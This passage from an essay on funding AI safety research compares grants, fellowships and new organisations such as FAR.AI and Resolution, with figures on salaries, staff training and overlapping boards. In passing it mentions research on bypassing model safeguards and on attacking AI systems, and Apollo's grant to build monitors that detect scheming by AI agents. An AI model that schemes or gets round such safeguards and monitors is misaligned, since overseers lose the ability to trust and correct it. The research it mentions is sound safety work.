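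Whether a test measures capability can depend even on its scoring rule. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a test of whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents' actions. Models' official R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records they recognised as harmless had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models on the official score.

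Wang and colleagues also show that small samples can mislead. Among the first seven models, those better at recognising harmless records seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks. The correlation between the two safety scores was −0.64 for those seven models but 0.02 for 18 models.

A funder could ask anyone who builds a safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend. Desai and colleagues have released their data, so developers could run a new benchmark on some of the same models at fairly low cost. This wouldn't help with theory or most interpretability research, where no established score exists. There, the funder has to rely on people who can judge the research, who are hard to hire, as Favaloro found at Open Philanthropy.

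### Who controls the topic?

The form of a grant affects how easily a professor can drift back to an old subject and what a student can do about it. The table describes the usual arrangements, which vary between universities.

| Form | Who chooses the topic | Can a student change supervisor? | What the funder can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project grant | The professor proposes it and the funder approves it | Rarely, since the money stays with the professor | Results against the proposal, before any renewal |
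| Start-up package | The new professor | Rarely, for the same reason | The professor's earlier papers, then spending reports |
| Endowed chair | The professor whom the university appoints | The chair usually pays for few or no students | The terms of the gift, and little after the appointment |
| Doctoral training centre | The centre sets a theme, and students agree projects with supervisors | Often, within the centre | The list of supervisors, thesis topics and graduates' jobs |
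| Student fellowship | The student, with a supervisor's consent | Usually, if another suitable supervisor agrees | The student's reports and papers |

#### Money held by the professor or the university

Professors can most easily relabel their own work when the funding is an endowed chair, a permanent post that a university pays for from an invested gift. Steven, a commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, expected universities to take the money, let professors do what they would have done anyway, and add "AGI safety" to press releases and CVs. He preferred project grants because a funder can compare each one with projects outside academia.

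Steven's prediction seems most likely to come true if a university gives the chair to someone it already employs. If the university has to recruit someone with a record of alignment research, the chair could bring a permanent safety group to a department without one. The funder loses its influence once the university makes the appointment, so it should settle that condition before it pays. Universities may refuse to give a donor any say in whom they appoint.

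Project grants let a funder stop paying when the work drifts from the funder's problem, but only if the funder reads the results and is willing to refuse a renewal. They also give the student the least protection. If the professor loses interest in safety halfway through the thesis, the student has to change topics too or find other funding.

A start-up package pays for a new professor's equipment and first students. This bet on a person is better than it sounds, because someone who has just finished several years of safety research has no older subject to relabel. The danger comes later, when the money has run out and the professor needs a strong publication record to get tenure.

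Doctoral training centres give students more choice. SAINTS, at the University of York, is a publicly funded British centre for PhD students working on the safety of autonomous systems. Students there can get help from people other than their main supervisor, and a centre can more easily move a student whose supervision isn't working. But a university usually wins funding for a centre by showing it is already strong in the subject. York has long worked on the safety engineering of machines such as vehicles and robots. This is safety research, but it may not be what a funder worried about superhuman AI wants.

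#### The Vitalik Buterin fellowship

A fellowship gives the money to the student. An early argument for funding safety PhDs this way was that students with their own money can negotiate for a better supervisor and more freedom, and that an interested student is one of the best ways to interest a professor in a new topic.

The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship, which the Future of Life Institute began in 2021, is the clearest attempt to prevent relabelling. According to the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, it pays tuition and fees for five years, a stipend of $40,000 a year at American, British and Canadian universities, and $10,000 for research expenses. Fellows have to work on existential safety, meaning research that could help prevent a catastrophe such as human extinction. Research on preventing collisions between driverless cars or making AI more competent qualifies only as part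 of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk.

The fellowship also required an advisor to confirm that they would support this research. Postdoctoral mentors had to commit to it in writing, according to Harvard's funding notice *Future of Life Institute*. One critic called the requirement reasonable, even necessary, but thought it gave professors a reason to be dishonest, since saying yes brings them a student at no cost. The critic knew something about roughly a dozen professors on the institute's list of academics interested in existential safety, and guessed that perhaps one or two of them would happily support a student with a truly exploratory project. The critic admitted this guess could be wrong.

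The confirmation probably works best for professors who already work on alignment, but they need it least. Six of the 17 fellows on the institute's page are at Berkeley, which had professors working on alignment years before the fellowship began. The confirmation matters most when a professor is new to the subject, but then the funder has little evidence that the promise is sincere. Later checks were light, since fellows only had to send a progress report of about a page each year.

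The fellowship's listed results show that even a careful definition is hard to enforce. Eleven of the 15 papers come from the lab of Zhijing Jin, a 2022 fellow who is now a professor. Some study how to bypass models' safeguards, but others study models' political biases and how content moderation differs between countries. These may be part of a wider plan, and the fellowship may not have paid for all of them. Still, a funder who wanted only research on existential risk would have to ask how they fit.

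The institute has also tried to control where fellows go afterwards. Its current terms require fellows who join a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI within two years of finishing to donate half their gross pay to charity, even if they work on safety there. Most safety funders would count such a job as a success. The pledge may keep some people out of companies the institute distrusts, but it may also put off strong students who want those jobs.

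A fellowship's main advantage is that a student can leave a supervisor who turns out not to care about safety and keep the funding. The fellowship would be stronger if the funder asked current students, and not only the professor, whether the group supports safety research. The funder could also name a second advisor from a safety organisation to help choose the topic and notice if it drifted. That would also address Shlegeris's complaint about supervisors, but it would take a few hours a month from someone whose skills are scarce in the field.

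Comparing professors who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly lost could also measure relabelling. People who don't know which professors won would classify each professor's papers from the three years before and after the grant decision. If the winners moved towards safety no more than the losers did, the funder mostly paid for work that would have happened anyway. The Alignment Project would suit this test because its economists' and physicists' earlier papers are easy to tell apart from alignment research.

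## What does a new organisation buy with the same money, and who trained its staff?

A funder who doubts that a professor will keep working on the chosen problem can instead pay people to work on it full time. Adam Gleave's nonprofit, FAR.AI, opened in July 2022. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) reports that by December 2023 the nonprofit had 12 full-time staff and had produced 13 academic papers. An American PhD student who started in autumn 2022 would have been in the second year by then, perhaps still taking courses.

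A new organisation can also get funding much faster than an academic lab can take on a PhD student. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the nonprofit Timaeus launched Resolution in June 2026 to look for principled reasons to trust an AI system before anyone builds it. Coefficient Giving confirmed a $160 million grant six weeks after their first conversation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of this, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. Resolution first planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. A later job advertisement, Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Operations Staff*, describes it as growing to more than 60 within six months.

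Hiring people full time doesn't give the funder complete control over what they study. Resolution's research directors have substantial freedom to choose their direction, and one new team works on agent foundations, the theory of what it means for something to have goals and make decisions. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, the post announcing the team, says that this work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. Coefficient Giving is in a hurry because it thinks superintelligence might arrive soon. Even so, these researchers chose to work on alignment, and they are much less likely than a professor with an established field to drift back to something unrelated.

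### Ten salaries or 65 students

Experienced researchers cost far more than PhD students. The average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. Nonprofits pay less than OpenAI, but still much more than a PhD stipend.

The table shows how many PhD students each salary would support for a year at two costs per student. The lower cost, $50,000, comes from the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) model. The higher cost, $100,000, is for an expensive American university that charges tuition and overheads to the grant.

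| Post | Salary | Students at $50,000 | Students at $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, research and engineering, 2025 | $70,000–140,000 | 1.4–2.8 | 0.7–1.4 |
| FAR.AI, research scientist | $120,000–190,000 | 2.4–3.8 | 1.2–1.9 |
| Resolution, level 3, in Berkeley | $236,000 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| Resolution, level 5, in Berkeley | $451,000 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Resolution, level 7, in Berkeley | $930,000 | 18.6 | 9.3 |

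The figures for Resolution come from its September 2026 job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*. Strong researchers who can carry a well-defined project from start to finish typically join at level 3 or 4, and someone who can lead a larger, less defined area would probably join at level 5. A level 5 hire is therefore close to a research lead and costs as much as nine students.

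Suppose Resolution hires a team of ten, with two people at level 5, four at level 4 ($346,000 each) and four at level 3. Their salaries come to $3.23 million a year, which would support about 65 students at the lower cost or 32 at the higher one. The team's full cost would support somewhat more students, because the employer also pays for benefits and offices. By CAIS's weights, 65 equally able students would produce about a third as much research each year as the ten employees. But the students would also be learning, and most of the employees already know how to do the job.

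A funder couldn't easily spend all of Resolution's $160 million grant on PhD students. At $250,000 to $500,000 for a five-year PhD, the money would support 320 to 640 students. With ten students to a group, they would need 32 to 64 professors able and willing to supervise safety research. CHAI has only 21 identifiable former PhD students after ten years.

High salaries also affect what other employers have to pay. In 2025 Timaeus offered at most $140,000 for a remote post. Resolution's level 3 salary for remote engineers is $141,000, according to Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer*, but engineers at that level in Berkeley get $95,000 more. CHAI, also in Berkeley, advertised a full-time research post at $124,200 to $156,000, according to UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026). Professors' groups can therefore hire trained people too, but CHAI would struggle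 to keep anyone who had an offer from Resolution.

### Where the staff learned to do research

The degrees of people at four organisations give a rough idea of how much each organisation relies on universities. The count below includes PhDs in progress. For FAR.AI, it covers Gleave and the 20 technical staff listed in *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* (July 2026). For Apollo Research, it covers the 17 people in technical or policy research listed on its *Team* page (January 2026). For Redwood Research, it covers only two prominent researchers, and for Timaeus, only the four people who joined Resolution's founding team.

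| Organisation | People counted | PhD finished or begun | No PhD mentioned | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | 21 | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| Redwood Research | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Apollo Research | 17 | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Timaeus | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The last column is long because staff lists give names and job titles but rarely degrees. Checking each profile would probably settle most of those cases. Without that check, the PhD column is a minimum and the table can't support percentages. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn did a PhD in machine learning, and its staff list uses the title "Dr." for Charlotte Stix, the head of governance. The one PhD counted at Timaeus is the mathematician Daniel Murfet, whose former university post implies a doctorate.

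Redwood Research is the best evidence that people without PhDs can run a good safety organisation. According to Redwood, its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, has a bachelor's degree in computer science and came from another safety nonprofit, and Ryan Greenblatt also has a bachelor's degree. For technical jobs, Redwood looks for experience in machine learning and software engineering and doesn't mention a degree. Coefficient Giving has nevertheless committed more than $70 million to it.

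FAR.AI draws more on universities. Its advertisement for a *Research Scientist* suggests a PhD or several years of research experience. According to their staff profiles, *Adam Gleave* has a PhD from Berkeley, *Chris Cundy* has one from Stanford and *Lars Yencken* has one from Melbourne, while *Kellin Pelrine* is still working on one in Montreal. Two engineers, *Levon Avagyan* and *Grace Cheong*, have master's degrees and learned much of their trade in companies.

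Most of this doctoral training doesn't look like a return on academic safety funding. Yencken's PhD was in computational linguistics. Two people missing from the July list also did their PhDs on other subjects. *Aaron Tucker* describes research at Cornell on learning people's preferences for search engines and language models, and *Dillon Bowen* describes a PhD in decision-making at the Wharton School. Universities and public agencies presumably paid for most of this, as they do for most doctorates in these subjects, so a safety funder who hires such people gets years of training that others funded.

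Academic safety funding may have helped in a smaller way. Gleave was a PhD student at CHAI, Cundy had worked there, Tucker had been an intern, and Bowen had done safety research through both CHAI and MATS. These are four of the five people named above who have finished PhDs. Gleave may simply have hired people he knew or whom old colleagues recommended. But the pattern also suggests that a university safety group can be useful to people doing PhDs elsewhere. They can come for a few months, learn which problems matter and meet future employers, but they wouldn't appear in a count of the group's own graduates.

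### If every funder hired trained people

One funder can hire from the existing supply of researchers without reducing it much, but if every funder does so, they compete for the same people. Sixty researchers would be a tenth of the roughly 600 who worked full time on technical safety in 2025. If all sixty came from other safety jobs, the field would gain no researchers, and the funding would be worthwhile only if it made them more productive.

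Resolution's founding team, for example, was already working on alignment at AISI and Timaeus, so Coefficient Giving isn't gaining new alignment researchers by funding them. It hopes to get more from the same people by putting them together, giving them far more computing power and automating part of their research. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that its recruiting may worsen the shortage.

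Recruiting from outside the field adds more. The philosophy position is open to applicants who can clearly explain why they are switching to alignment, and the advertisement lists ethics, psychology and the philosophy of language as welcome expertise. If Resolution hires an epistemologist who would otherwise have written about something else, it gains a trained safety researcher in a few months without taking one from elsewhere in the field. The supply of such people is large and would continue even if safety funders never paid for another PhD.

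But someone who switches still has to learn what matters for safety, usually from people who already know. Universities will keep producing mathematicians and programmers whatever safety funders do, but they may not keep producing people with years of practice at choosing safety problems. Several employers told MATS they lacked such people.

### Gleave and FAR.AI

Open Philanthropy awarded Gleave his fellowship only three months before FAR.AI opened. The fellowship can't have taught him much, so his career is weak evidence that it produced a large return.

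The PhD as a whole deserves more credit for FAR.AI's research. When he won the fellowship, Gleave was investigating whether AI systems that play better than any human could still lose to an opponent that behaves strangely. FAR.AI's research on robustness later included demonstrations that superhuman systems are vulnerable in this way. Gleave apparently got both the research question and the skills to pursue it at university, before the new organisation gave him a staff.

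FAR.AI now employs 43 people, 20 of them technical, and runs events and a shared office for safety researchers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that it secured commitments of more than $30 million in 2025. If CHAI helped Gleave become capable of building FAR.AI, this one unusual graduate may account for a large part of the return on CHAI's early funding.

Some of the money has gone back to universities. Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI $12 million to distribute to academics and independent researchers, according to *Grantmaking*, FAR.AI's account of its own grants. The four listed recipients are at UC Berkeley, UC Santa Barbara, the University of Maryland and ETH Zurich. The ETH Zurich grant went to Florian Tramèr for work on several ways to attack AI systems.

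Giving the money through FAR.AI lets people who do safety research themselves choose the professors, which makes relabelling harder to get away with. But FAR.AI has had so little time to assess proposals that it considered only researchers nominated by trusted experts. This would have excluded good professors whom nobody in the field knew, who are the most likely to bring safety research to a new department.

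### Timaeus and Resolution

Timaeus began as a six-month research project with $143,000 in August 2023. The money came through Manifund, which gives individuals small budgets to make grants from. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) reports that Timaeus then received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that autumn and grants of $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, and merged with Resolution in June 2026. Jesse Hoogland, a founder of Timaeus, said the first grant let the team start months earlier than it otherwise would have.

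The next grant was much larger. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, called the $160 million "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

Manifund compares the early donors to investors in a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides that by the roughly $600,000 that Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. This measures later fundraising, so it reflects Coefficient Giving's opinion of the team more than how much safer AI has become. Manifund was also raising money for more grants of the same kind. One could claim a 60-fold return on Gleave's PhD the same way, by dividing FAR.AI's $30 million by $500,000, a generous estimate of the degree's cost.

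The calculation also leaves out what universities contributed. Murfet was head of research at Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how learning systems settle on one solution over another. He had made significant contributions to other areas of pure mathematics and held a lectureship at the University of Melbourne that the Alignment Journal equates to a tenured American professorship. The university had paid for years of that work. Timaeus and the donors who made the first grant got a mature mathematician without paying for any of his training.

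### When supervisors leave

Murfet can spend more time on alignment now than when he had to teach and sit on committees, but a permanent academic can train PhD students for decades. When Melbourne refills a post like that, it may hire a mathematician with no interest in AI.

Companies also recruit from universities. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematics professor at Toronto who won a Fields Medal in 2026, is now a researcher on OpenAI's safety team. A commenter on Gleave's essay in favour of PhDs worried that many academics willing to supervise safety students were leaving for industry, which would limit how many students the field could train however much money it had.

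The damage depends on whom the employer hires. Tsimerman was mainly a pure mathematician, so OpenAI probably gained a safety researcher without the field losing a supervisor of safety PhDs. He also still holds his Toronto professorship. If a company hired a professor with eight students working on alignment, those students might have to change topic or finish under someone who knew much less about the subject.

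How much this loss matters to a funder should also depend on how heavily it discounts future research. At CAIS's discount of 20% a year, research done ten years from now counts for about 11% of the same research today, so the students a professor would have trained in the 2030s hardly matter. At 5% a year it counts for 60%, and hiring the professor away looks like a much bigger loss.

Universities can lose sympathetic grantmakers in the same way. Resolution's founders include people who ran the Alignment Project. Their departure may be one reason AISI is unlikely to repeat the project this year, though a change in budget or priorities could equally explain that.

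### Training outside universities

New organisations and companies replace some of the trainers they hire away. Anthropic, for example, runs a fellowship for people who want to move into safety research. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* reports that the stipend is $2,100 a week and that more than 40% of fellows were hired full-time. These figures are second-hand, but if the stipend is about right, fellows are paid at a rate of about $109,000 a year, more than twice CAIS's figure for a PhD student.

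Even so, the fellowship could be a bargain for philanthropists, because Anthropic pays for it. Nobody knows how many of the fellows Anthropic would have hired anyway, so the hiring rate may be largely a selection effect. Fellows, like PhD students, could also take their skills out of safety work, since someone who learns to run experiments on large models could move to a team that makes those models more capable.

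Redwood has also run training programmes, including MLAB and REMIX, for which Chris MacLeod developed the teaching material (*Chris MacLeod*). It now directs people who want a fellowship to MATS or Astra. Staff of new organisations often teach in such programmes. For example, Alex Holness-Tofts, one of Resolution's founders, is a MATS mentor on founding organisations and building the field (MATS, *Alex Holness-Tofts*), subjects that few professors could teach.

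People can also learn by doing the work with very little support. Manifund (2026) cites Joseph Bloom, who had been researching independently for six months when he received $25,000 in 2023 to continue for another six. He now leads work on model transparency at AISI. Manifund picked this case from a list of its best grants, so it doesn't show what usually happens. Apollo grew from eight people in 2023 to around forty, so it probably had to train many of its own managers.

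By contrast, growth seems to have led Timaeus away from training. When it launched in 2023, it described its main focus as "research and research-training" and was also spending time on outreach to academics. Resolution, which Timaeus later joined, doesn't plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring. Resolution admits that this may reduce opportunities for younger researchers, and that healthy sciences have usually relied on strong contact between generations. It has asked for ideas, such as postdoc-like posts, and is talking to organisations that focus on training.

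The decision makes sense for Resolution. If superintelligence might arrive within a few years, each hour a senior researcher spends teaching a beginner takes time from research when it matters most. But every organisation in a hurry can reason this way and expect somebody else to do the training. Universities are less likely to leave it to others, because supervising students is part of a professor's job and the students do much of the group's research.

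### Standing with companies and governments

Organisations outside universities can earn a reputation without professors, at least among the people who use their results. Apollo has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, according to Manifund. It also won a grant from a fund run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo and the California Institute of Technology among the 11 recipients who shared more than $5 million. FAR.AI says it tests models with developers and government institutes, and that it found major problems in an Anthropic model on the day of the model's release.

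A company that lets an outside group test an unreleased model is taking a risk, so it presumably thinks the group is competent. This standing differs from academic legitimacy. It makes the group's results more likely to change a product, but it won't persuade a physics department to create a post in alignment. It is also less secure, because a company that dislikes a report can choose another tester next time.

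People who move into government take some of this standing with them. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where the model-testing group METR began as a project, and later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving went the other way, serving as chief scientist at the UK's AISI before co-founding Resolution. Governments evidently regard some of these people as experts, whether or not they hold university posts.

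### The small circle

The same connections make it hard for outsiders to tell who is independent of whom. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from the companies whose models it evaluates, and that METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving and other organisations close to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much AI safety funding. Christiano is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving.

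The organisations' boards also overlap. Gleave sits on METR's board and has advised both Timaeus and a fund that makes AI safety grants, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Adam Gleave*. Lawrence Chan, the former CHAI student who joined METR, is secretary of FAR.AI's board. Redwood's early board included Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, and Open Philanthropy's staff often worked in an office that Redwood ran, according to an early hiring notice from Redwood Research.

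None of this shows that anyone changed a result or made a bad grant. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these conflicts in good faith, and in a field that stayed small for so long, many people were bound to have worked together. These connections also save time, because people are quicker to trust someone they have worked with. But a minister who asks three organisations about the same danger may think their answers are independent, when the people giving them trained together, share directors and depend on the same funder.

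Resolution is only partly independent. It stayed outside the AI companies partly so that it would be free to say so loudly if it found that alignment is harder than they hope. But Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now, though Resolution hopes to raise money elsewhere later. The published conditions on the last $52 million offer some protection because they concern hiring and computing, not what the research finds.

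Paying professors would bring in outside judgment only if they came from outside the existing AI safety network. CHAI is a university centre, but its executive director advises FAR.AI, and two former CHAI students help run FAR.AI. A statistician with a university salary and no safety grants would add more independence than another professor from that network. FAR.AI has several funders, including Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so no single one can close it by withdrawing. This protects its researchers if they displease a funder, but they could still share the mistakes of their friends in the network.
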